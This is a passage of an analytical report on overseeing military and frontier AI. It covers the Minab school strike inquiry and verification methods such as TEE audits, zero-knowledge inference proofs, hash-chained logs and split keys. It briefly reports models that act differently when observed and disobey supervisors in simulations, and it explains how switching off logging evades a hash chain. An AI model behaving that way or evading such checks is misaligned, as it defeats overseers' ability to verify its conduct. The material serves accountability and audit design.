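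Agency lawyers can object before a strike takes place or an agency buys a tool, while courts and committees usually cannot. The lawyers already hold clearances, but the officials in charge of a compartment decide which of them to admit. They may also be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a model. They work for the people whose plans they review, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top military lawyers in February 2025, as House Democrats recalled in a letter (Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, 2026).

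Whistleblowers can reveal problems that no inspector thought to ask about. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a complaint, unrelated to AI, that Major Stephen Ramsbottom made to both armed services committees in November 2026. Ramsbottom, who had survived the strike in Kuwait, said senior officers had ignored warnings about the base's defences. An intelligence employee with a classified complaint normally has to take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The agency's head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. Compartments also limit what a whistleblower knows. An analyst who noticed that a building had changed its use may never learn that a model later ranked the building as a target.

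### How Britain differs

Britain gives its legislators less access to secrets than the United States does, but it gives one of its inspectors strong powers. The Prime Minister nominates the members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Ministers can withhold some information from the committee, and the Prime Minister can have passages removed from its reports. The committee marks these removals with asterisks, so readers can see that text is missing.

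The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, checks how the intelligence agencies use powers such as phone tapping. Officials must by law give the commissioner the documents and system access needed for this work. If an agency uses AI to sort intercepted messages, the commissioner's inspectors can therefore examine what the software did instead of relying on a briefing. However, the Prime Minister can remove material from the commissioner's published reports. The commissioner also doesn't routinely review how the armed forces choose targets.

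### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to suggest the missile was American, but officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that some personnel knew within hours that it was American.

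Most of what is publicly known about that investigation comes from unnamed officials, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). With other press reports, their accounts give the following sequence:

- By about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and play markings.
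- In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a tool with no connection to the main targeting database. Later reviews of the site also left the database uncorrected.
- Before the war, planners loaded the site into the Maven Smart System, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders plan strikes. It cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.
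- The targeting systems warned that some records were out of date, but senior commanders approved some of those strikes anyway. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays this from CNN, whose sources said commanders acted for "expediency".
- No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Central Command had cut its team of these specialists from ten people to one.

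AI's role is less clear. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The officials who spoke about the investigation said some personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information, though it is unknown why they expected this.

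Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target. The feature has reportedly caught some anomalies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike at a school in Iran. *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* (Manson and Chang) quotes him as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here". But he also said the company has no access to information about exactly how the military used its models, so Anthropic can't confirm from its own records that the principle was obeyed.

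Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that no published reporting establishes that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Even if people supplied the wrong label, software could have moved the site up the list or given reviewers less time to notice the mistake, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it did.

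Speed can also multiply old errors. If 0.5% of target records contain a serious mistake, a list of 1,000 targets has about five such records and a list of 13,000 has about 65. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says the biggest risk is that nobody checks an operation's results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

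### What an inquiry would need

In July, 25 senators sent a letter citing press accounts that investigators of the Iran school strike had submitted their report in April (U.S. Senate, 2026). The senators asked for the complete, unredacted investigation for Congress and an unclassified version for the public. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Eleven days after the letter, Kaine (2026), one of the senators, asked who else had to sign off on the report and by what criteria.

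In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to hold back the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still secret on 26 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike, that they acted recklessly, and that the strike was a war crime. Its report, which also covered other events, drew on interviews with 73 people, satellite images, photographs, videos and expert information, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. Such evidence can show what a building looked like, but an inquiry would need internal records to establish what appeared on a targeting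 officer's screen.

| Question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| When did someone last check the site's label? | The edit history of its entries in the targeting databases |
| Who could have acted on the 2019 note? | The note, the list of people with access to it, and messages about it |
| Did a warning appear for this site, and who overrode it? | A log of warnings and responses, with names and times |
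| What did AI contribute? | The model version, its instructions and input, its ranking, and any legal text before people edited it |
| How closely did people review the target? | The times at which each reviewer opened and approved the file, and the lawyers' notes |
| What did staff think Maven checked? | Training materials, the contract and internal messages |

Within two weeks of the strike, Jacobs and other House Democrats raised two of these points. They asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. They requested an answer by 20 March, but Military Times reported four days later that they were still waiting. An earlier U.S. Senate (2026) letter asked which systems the military used and which level of command authorised the strike.

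An auditor can investigate most of the reported failures without any knowledge of neural networks, since ordinary database logs can be used to trace an unread note or an overridden warning. Deeks's point about opaque models matters more for the ranking. To test the ranking, investigators could run the same version of the software on the same data many times, then correct the site's label and run it again. If the school dropped off the list, the wrong label was probably decisive. They could also change only the date of the last check, to see whether the software took account of how old its information was. These tests are possible only if someone kept the exact model and settings, which the Pentagon's move to other suppliers makes less certain.

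### The argument for secrecy

A government has strong reasons to keep even an accurate account of a classified AI system secret, because an opponent who knows how the system works can deceive it. Suppose a system finds 90% of missile launchers in the open but only 30% of those under a certain type of netting. If the government publishes both figures, the opponent can hide all its launchers under that netting, and the system will miss 70 out of 100 instead of 10.

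Publishing the rules that protect civilians could be even more dangerous. If an opponent learns that an army takes buildings with murals and a playground off its target list, the opponent can paint murals on a missile store or move missiles next to a real school, which might put more children at risk. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the Minab school was on an active cruise missile base.

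Small disclosures can also reveal more when combined. A list of data sources shows what a country's satellites can see, and the date of the last check shows where they haven't looked lately. An army can change a stolen password in minutes, but it may need months to retrain and retest a model whose weakness has been disclosed. Until then, every unit that uses the model has that weakness. Analysts who expect their doubts to appear in a newspaper may also stop writing them down.

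Supporters of oversight reply that inspectors with clearances can study classified details without publishing them. An inspector could read the detection rates and tell the public only that the school's record was out of date and that the correction was in an unconnected database. This would teach an opponent almost nothing about fooling the software. The argument for secrecy is strong for detection rates, intelligence sources and the exact rules for rejecting a target. It is much weaker for the basic cause of a mistake, and weaker still as a reason to withhold the full report from committees that regularly handle secrets.

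Citizens can't check an inspector who publishes nothing, and redactions can remove most of what the public would learn from a report. The Army's report on the Kuwait drone strike is nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted. After officers briefed them on it, several bereaved relatives told CBS News they were frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability. A reasonable minimum is for inspectors to publish their main conclusions, mark every deletion, and list the records they requested but didn't receive.

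### Why missile inspections are a poor model

Countries that want to limit each other's military AI also have no physical object like a missile to measure. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, whose first stage looked the same. Inspectors told them apart without seeing inside the warheads, by measuring the neutrons the warheads emitted. The readings differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one.

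Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that nobody can tell from the outside whether a model will escalate a conflict or obey an order not to launch. An inspector could check that two model files are identical, but this wouldn't reveal how either would behave. A state also has to build an extra missile before it can hide it, whereas it can copy a model's weights in hours and retrain the copy after the inspectors leave.

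Inspectors could test the model's behaviour instead. In one study, five older models, including GPT-4, all escalated simulated conflicts. A later study of 12 models found that some disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Such tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but can't prove that it is safe, because researchers have also found models that behave differently when they appear to be being observed. The state might also show inspectors one model and use another.

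Deeks doubts that states could enforce limits on military AI and expects more from domestic law. Patel thinks slow diplomacy can still be worthwhile, since the UN took 18 years after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to approve a binding covenant on civil and political rights, which took effect ten years later. But arms control has been weakening. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and the Biological Weapons Convention has never had a working system of inspections.

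Oversight may best start with computing power, because large data centres leave physical traces that outsiders can measure. Help Net Security suggests monitoring the computing that each country devotes to military AI, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material. But a military model can look just like a civilian one, and a state could train a model in a civilian data centre and then give the weights to its army. Even an accurate measurement would show only how much computing a country had used, not what its models would do in a crisis.

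## Inspecting a system without copying its secrets

Inspectors told Soviet missiles apart by counting neutrons, without seeing inside a warhead. AI inspectors can often do something similar, because they need to learn much less than the data contains. For example, a regulator doesn't need a copy of the weights to check whether a company's public model is the one that passed its safety tests. The simplest method is to let the inspector look at the data under supervision. More demanding methods rely less on people and more on hardware or mathematics, but they answer narrower questions.

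### Supervised access on the owner's premises

A supervised visit might run as follows:

1. The owner and the inspector agree on the questions, the relevant records, and what the inspector's notes may contain.
2. The inspector works at the owner's offices, on a computer that can display files but can't copy them to a disk or send them out.
3. The owner's system records every file the inspector opens.
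4. A reviewer checks the notes against the agreed limits before the inspector takes them away.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for them, an AI model could summarise it. The auditors would then depend on the model's summaries, so someone both sides trust should compare a sample of them with the originals.

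Supervised access suits open-ended questions, since an inspector who finds something odd in one document can ask for another. The inspector still has to trust that the owner has provided every relevant document and that the model on the test machine is the one customers use, and the owner has to trust the inspector not to pass on what they learn.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four assurance levels, according to how much the auditors rely on what the company tells them. They put the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level. METR's later placement inside Anthropic brings wider access, which the second level requires, but METR still has to trust the company's records.

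These inspections mainly require skilled people's time. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, for example, took 18 person-days. The findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

### Research interfaces that keep the weights inside

Some questions call for experiments on a model's internals. Under an arrangement called structured access, researchers run them through an interface while the weights stay on the owner's servers:

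1. The owner lists the permitted operations, such as reading one layer's internal signals, changing them, or retraining a temporary copy.
2. The researcher writes an experiment, perhaps trying it first on a model whose weights are public.
3. The owner's server runs the experiment on the real model.
4. The interface returns results of an agreed type and counts how much it has returned.

The risk of theft depends heavily on what the interface returns. Suppose a researcher wants to run a lie detector on 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, and the chosen layer produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token. Sending out the raw signals would release 48 gigabytes of data about the model's workings. If the detector instead runs on the owner's server and returns one four-byte score per transcript, the researcher gets the same scores and only 12 kilobytes leave the server.

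A finished detector, though, finds only what its designer thought of, so a researcher limited to one may miss unexpected patterns that browsing the raw signals could reveal. A sensible compromise is to let researchers explore the raw signals on site but allow only scores to leave.

The owner runs the interface, so the researcher has to trust that it connects to the right model and returns genuine signals, not substitutes like those in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. The owner can also read the researcher's questions unless the two sides arrange otherwise.

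An experiment typically takes about as much computing power as running the model normally, or more if it involves retraining. Building the interface and working out what it can leak probably require more resources, but there is little evidence on how much.

### Audits inside trusted execution environments

A company and an auditor may each have a secret to keep from the other. The company wants to hide the weights, and the auditor wants to hide the test questions, since the company could train its model to pass a test it had seen. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure in which the two secrets meet only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE):

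1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the company first loads it, encrypted, into a TEE that produces a smaller copy with less precise numbers. This TEE signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions.
2. A fresh TEE starts and proves which code it is running. The company and the auditor check the proof, then encrypt the model and the tests so that only this TEE can open them.
3. The TEE runs the tests on the model and releases a single overall result.
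4. It publishes a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
5. When a member of the public later uses the model, another TEE checks that the loaded model has the published hash. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

Step 3 releases only a single result, which protects the weights from a dishonest auditor who might write test code to leak them. The prototype's model has 8 billion parameters of four bits each, or 32 billion bits. If each audit released a 32-bit score, copying the weights this way would take a billion audits.

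The prototype ran a small, less precise version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Schnabl and colleagues compared it with the same version on ordinary processors and with the more precise original on a graphics chip (GPU).

| | In the enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | Same hourly price, no enclave | GPU, more precise model |
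|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times compared with a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. At the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

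Most of the delay comes from using an ordinary processor, since the enclave is only about 10% slower than the same number of cores without one. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with their own TEEs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 7% on Nvidia's H100, which suggests that the cost could be lower still for a model that fits on one chip.

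The difference in accuracy is a more serious limitation. The signed statement from step 1 proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. The small model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge, partly because it had less room for text. An auditor who tests the small model for dangerous abilities might therefore underestimate those of the large one.

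Both sides also have to trust the hardware maker. In the prototype, Amazon both makes the hardware and runs the machines. Researchers have used cheap equipment to extract TEE signing keys from other makers' chips, and someone with such a key could sign a passing result for an audit that never happened. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. But this puts the weights in more places, and a single broken TEE could leak them.

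*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) adapts the idea to individual decisions. A public agency uses an AI model to help score grant applications, and keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model. For each application, the TEE signs a record that links the hash of the original file, the hash of the cleaned-up text the model received, the versions of the model and the rules, and the score. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check whether the agency dropped part of the application, used the wrong rules or changed the score afterwards.

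As Bicakci stresses, the record doesn't show that the score was fair. But if a targeting system had signed such a record each time it ranked a building, investigators of the Minab strike could establish which model ranked the school and what information it had.

### Zero-knowledge proofs about a model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. It relies on mathematics, so the checker doesn't have to trust a chip maker. Allen and colleagues caution that people often use "ZK" for any short proof that a computer did a calculation correctly, even one that hides nothing.

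These proofs use random checks to avoid repeating the whole calculation. Suppose a table of weights has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a server claims that multiplying it by (5, 6) gives 17 and 39. In advance, the checker picks two secret random numbers, say 2 and 3, and combines the rows: 2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (11, 16). The checker then compares two sums:

- from the server's answer, 2 × 17 + 3 × 39 = 151
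- from the combined row, 11 × 5 + 16 × 6 = 151

If the server had returned 40 instead of 39, the first sum would be 154. When the random numbers are large and the server doesn't have them, a false answer has almost no chance of passing. A full zero-knowledge system runs many similar checks on numbers that stay hidden from the checker.

The largest model with measured proving times appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses roughly 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced the system that handled it, FlashProve, in November. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework meant to scale to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. FlashProve works as follows:

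1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and publishes a fingerprint of its weights.
2. The provider runs the model on a user's request.
3. The prover, a separate program, creates a proof that a model with that fingerprint gives this reply to this prompt.
4. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives performance figures for the system. The fingerprint takes about 39 minutes to make and lasts for roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second when it handles many requests together. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a computer without a GPU can check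 it in 17 to 21 seconds. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, cites a proving time of 58.8 seconds for a single request.

These proofs still take a lot of computing time, but that time has fallen fast. According to *DiFR* (2025), an earlier system needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that a system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model that FlashProve used. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) judged that proofs of this kind still needed research and found no supplier offering them. FlashProve addresses part of that objection, but it is a research prototype that Anthropic doesn't plan to maintain.

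FlashProve proves much less than a user might assume. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than most real conversations contain. By default, each proof covers only one new token, the one the model rates most likely. The provider can choose to have every token of a reply checked, but against a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't cover the random sampling that chatbots normally use to choose words. The proof hides the model's weights but not its design, and Infobae adds that the time it takes to produce the proof might leak information about the weights.

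The model in the proof also differs slightly from the one companies normally run. Ordinary systems use floating-point numbers, which they round as they go, while FlashProve uses whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. This is unsurprising, because the two versions disagreed on at least 6.8% of tokens in Anthropic's tests. If disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than one time in 1,000. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to prove its replies.

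*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) offers some evidence that this is practical. A whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B scored within two percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A similar version of an older Qwen model ran as fast as a common 8-bit version when serving one user, and at 79% of its speed when serving 32. Sable's proofs cover whole replies, including the random choice of words, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens, and take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But they aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable is suitable for auditing models whose weights are already public.

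*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the provider's normal system unchanged. The provider records the calculation as it happens, and a proof later checks a random sample of it, allowing for rounding. Twenty random samples miss the problem about once in a million tries if half of the calculation is wrong, but 12% of the time if only a tenth is wrong. A provider could also keep retrying until the sample missed its cheating, so Song's default uses 315 samples. Even then, the guarantee covers only cheating that affects at least half of the computation or half of the reply. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would take 2,073 samples.

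Song's main test took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof that this version protects secrets is unfinished. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs even less computation, in which the provider commits to a record of the calculation and then reveals small parts of it. On a 7-billion-parameter model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12, while an older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds to produce its proof. But each check reveals some of the weights, so the method is a poor choice for an owner who wants to keep them secret.

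A regulator could keep costs down by asking for proofs of only some replies. The provider would have to commit to every reply before learning which ones the regulator would pick. If the provider used the wrong model for 1% of requests, 300 randomly chosen proofs would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Proving one request in 1,000 at 94 times the normal cost adds about 9% to the cost of processing prompts.

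According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, it is feasible with current methods, and commercially useful, to prove which version of a model is running. The same proof could reveal that a dishonest employee or a hacker had swapped the model. But it can't show that the model is safe. A regulator can use it to rely on earlier test results only if the tests were good and the testers used that same version.

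Proofs about training are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but for a challenge of only 512 tokens, while frontier models train on trillions. Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the tools that treaties limiting AI would need most and among the least mature. For now, the EU, the United States and Britain rely on companies to report how much computing they used.

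### Logs that reveal later changes

Many investigations depend on records of what happened months earlier. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash, or fingerprint, of the previous entry, so changing an old entry invalidates every later one.

A real hash is too long to work out by hand, but a simple rule can illustrate the idea. Suppose a server logs how many files each employee copies. It computes each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the number of files, and keeping the last two digits. For the first entry, it uses 00 as the previous fingerprint.

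| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana copies 4 files | 00 | 7 × 0 + 4 = 4 | 04 |
| 2 | Ben copies 25 files | 04 | 7 × 4 + 25 = 53 | 53 |
| 3 | Ana copies 2 files | 53 | 7 × 53 + 2 = 373 | 73 |

Ben later changes his 25 to 3. The second entry's fingerprint becomes 7 × 4 + 3 = 31, but the third entry still contains 53, so anyone who checks the chain finds the mismatch. Ben can hide it by putting 31 in the third entry too, which changes that entry's fingerprint to 19, the last two digits of 7 × 31 + 2 = 219. The log is consistent again, but it now ends in 19 instead of 73.

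Only an inspector who wrote down 73 when Ana copied her two files will notice that the log was altered. The owner therefore has to give the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside, such as a regulator or a court. If the owner does this every hour, an intruder has at most an hour to alter an entry undetected. Inspectors should also compare the fingerprints they receive, or the owner could show each of them a different log.

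The simple rule is easy to cheat, because 125 files would give the second entry the same fingerprint as 25. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so chaining a million entries takes 32 megabytes and very little computing. With a hash tree like the one Tinfoil uses for model weights, an inspector can check one entry out of a million using about 20 hashes.

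The chain protects the entries in the log, but it can't reveal an event that was never logged. Suppose Ben switches off the logging program before copying his 25 files and switches it back on afterwards. Ana's two files then become the second entry, with the fingerprint 7 × 4 + 2 = 30. The log runs from 04 to 30, and every check passes even though the log has no record of Ben's copying.

This also happens without malice. For months, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors' traffic, and so was the record of what they would have flagged. A hash chain would have passed every check during that time.

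Inspectors can find some missing events by comparing records from separate systems. If the module that holds the encryption keys released three keys and the file server logged only two copies, someone has to explain the difference. If the system also writes a test entry at regular intervals, such as every minute, a gap in those entries would show when the logging program was off. These measures work only if the person hiding the event can't control both systems. The chain doesn't help inspectors detect an entry that was false when it was written, because it preserves whatever was recorded.

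### Keys held for oversight

Some records have to stay encrypted until an investigation needs them, and their owner may not want to open them. An obvious remedy is to make an extra copy of the key for the authorities, and there are several ways to do this.

An authority could hold a master key that opens the records of every company it supervises. Inspections would be quick and owners couldn't obstruct them, but owners also couldn't tell when someone misused the key. A thief who got the key could open all of those records.

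Alternatively, the owner, the regulator and a court could each hold a share of the key. If any two shares are enough, the regulator and the court can open the records without the owner's help. But the owner and the regulator can also open them without the court, which may be a problem if the records contain other people's data. If all three shares are needed, the owner can block an investigation by losing its share.

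A better arrangement splits the key into two parts, neither of which works alone. The court holds one part, and the owner and the regulator each hold a copy of the other. Opening the records always requires the court and either the owner or the regulator.

With release on court order, the owner keeps the only copy of its key and must open specific records if a judge orders it to. The order can be narrow, requiring only the data keys to one week's logs, for example, and leaving everything else locked. However, the owner may refuse or destroy the key, and the court can only punish the owner afterwards.

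The table assumes that each key holder independently has a 1% chance per year of having its key or share stolen. The 1% is chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a thief can use the extra copy | Who can block access |
|---|---|---|
| Master key with one authority | 1% | Nobody except the authority |
| Any two of owner, regulator and court | 0.03% | Any two together |
| Court plus either owner or regulator | 0.02% | The court, or the other two together |
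| All three | 0.0001% | Any one of them |
| Release on court order | No extra copy | The owner, by breaking the law |

The real risks of split keys are higher, because one flaw in the software that combines the shares could expose the whole key.

### The case against built-in access

Cryptographers have opposed extra keys for decades. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 13 other security specialists responded to American and British officials who wanted guaranteed access to encrypted messages and devices. They made these arguments:

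- Good messaging systems delete each key soon after using it, so a later theft reveals no old messages. Guaranteed access would require someone to keep the keys or a way to recover them.
- Someone who gets the key to a conversation may also be able to forge messages in it.
- Access systems add complexity, and complexity leads to security flaws.
- Whoever stores the access keys becomes a very attractive target.
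- If one government gets access, others will demand it too, including governments that persecute their critics.

Past failures support them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, one of the 15, found a way to use the US government's Clipper encryption chip while defeating its built-in police access. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in a Greek telephone network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In November 2024, American agencies said that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

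The officials in that debate wanted access to private people's messages and devices. By contrast, a company already keeps its logs and the keys to them for years, so an oversight key doesn't force it to give up the protection of deleting keys. The system is also much smaller. It might cover a few key-storage devices at a few dozen companies, rather than billions of phones, so specialists could examine every part of it. Private people have a right to keep their conversations from the state, but a company that sells a powerful product has a much weaker claim to hide its safety records from a regulator.

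The argument about targets applies at least as strongly to companies. A master key to the weights of every leading AI developer might be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than any one company's network, and few regulators could protect the key against such an attacker. The key would also be unnecessary, because an inspector can study the weights on the owner's machines. Oversight keys should therefore open only logs and decision records.

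The argument about other governments still partly holds. A company that operates in 20 countries could face 20 demands for a key. Limiting each key to records of activity in the country that demanded it would help, but a single model serves users everywhere, and its training records can't be divided by country.

Logs may also contain customers' conversations. The original case against built-in access applies almost fully to these, because the people who wrote them are private individuals, regardless of who owns the server. A company can encrypt conversations under different keys from its records of staff actions, software versions and safety alerts, and give the oversight body access only to those records.

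An army answers to its own state, so it can refuse foreign demands for a key. But its enemies will try much harder to steal one, and a leak could lead to deaths, so a master key held outside the army is hard to justify. A split key is easier to defend if it opens only records of past decisions, and if the court and the inspector general can protect their shares as well as the army protects its own. It must never be the key that controls a weapon, because anyone who stole it could then control the weapon too.

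Holding a key also doesn't give anyone the legal right to use it, and the US Secretary of Defense could still stop an inspector general's investigation. The main benefit of a split key is that the army couldn't make the records unreadable before a court or a later government asks for them, as long as others also hold copies of the encrypted files.

The device that makes each record should sign it with a key that no oversight body holds, so that investigators can read the records without being able to forge them.

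### Choosing a method for the question

Most investigations need a combination of methods. A regulator might read documents on site, use a hash-chained log to check that nobody has altered them, and ask for attestation that the model in service is the one the documents describe.

| Inspector's question | Suitable method | What the inspector still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Did managers ignore a warning? | Supervised reading and interviews | The owner has produced all the relevant records |
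| Do the model's internals show signs of lying? | Research interface | The interface connects to the real model, and the detector works on this kind of lie |
| How does the model score on a secret test? | Audit in a TEE | The hardware is sound, and the test measures the right thing |
| Is the public using the model that passed? | Attestation, or zero-knowledge proofs of sampled replies if nobody trusts the hardware | The hardware for attestation, or the proof software for sampled proofs |
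| Which model and input led to this decision? | Signed record from a TEE | The hardware is sound, and the input was accurate |
| Did the company train the model as it claims? | Supervised access to training records, since proofs cover only small models | The records are complete and genuine |
| Has anyone changed the log? | Hash chain, with fingerprints held outside | The system logged the event in the first place |
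| Can a court open records if the owner refuses? | Split key | The holders protect their shares, and someone has kept the encrypted records |
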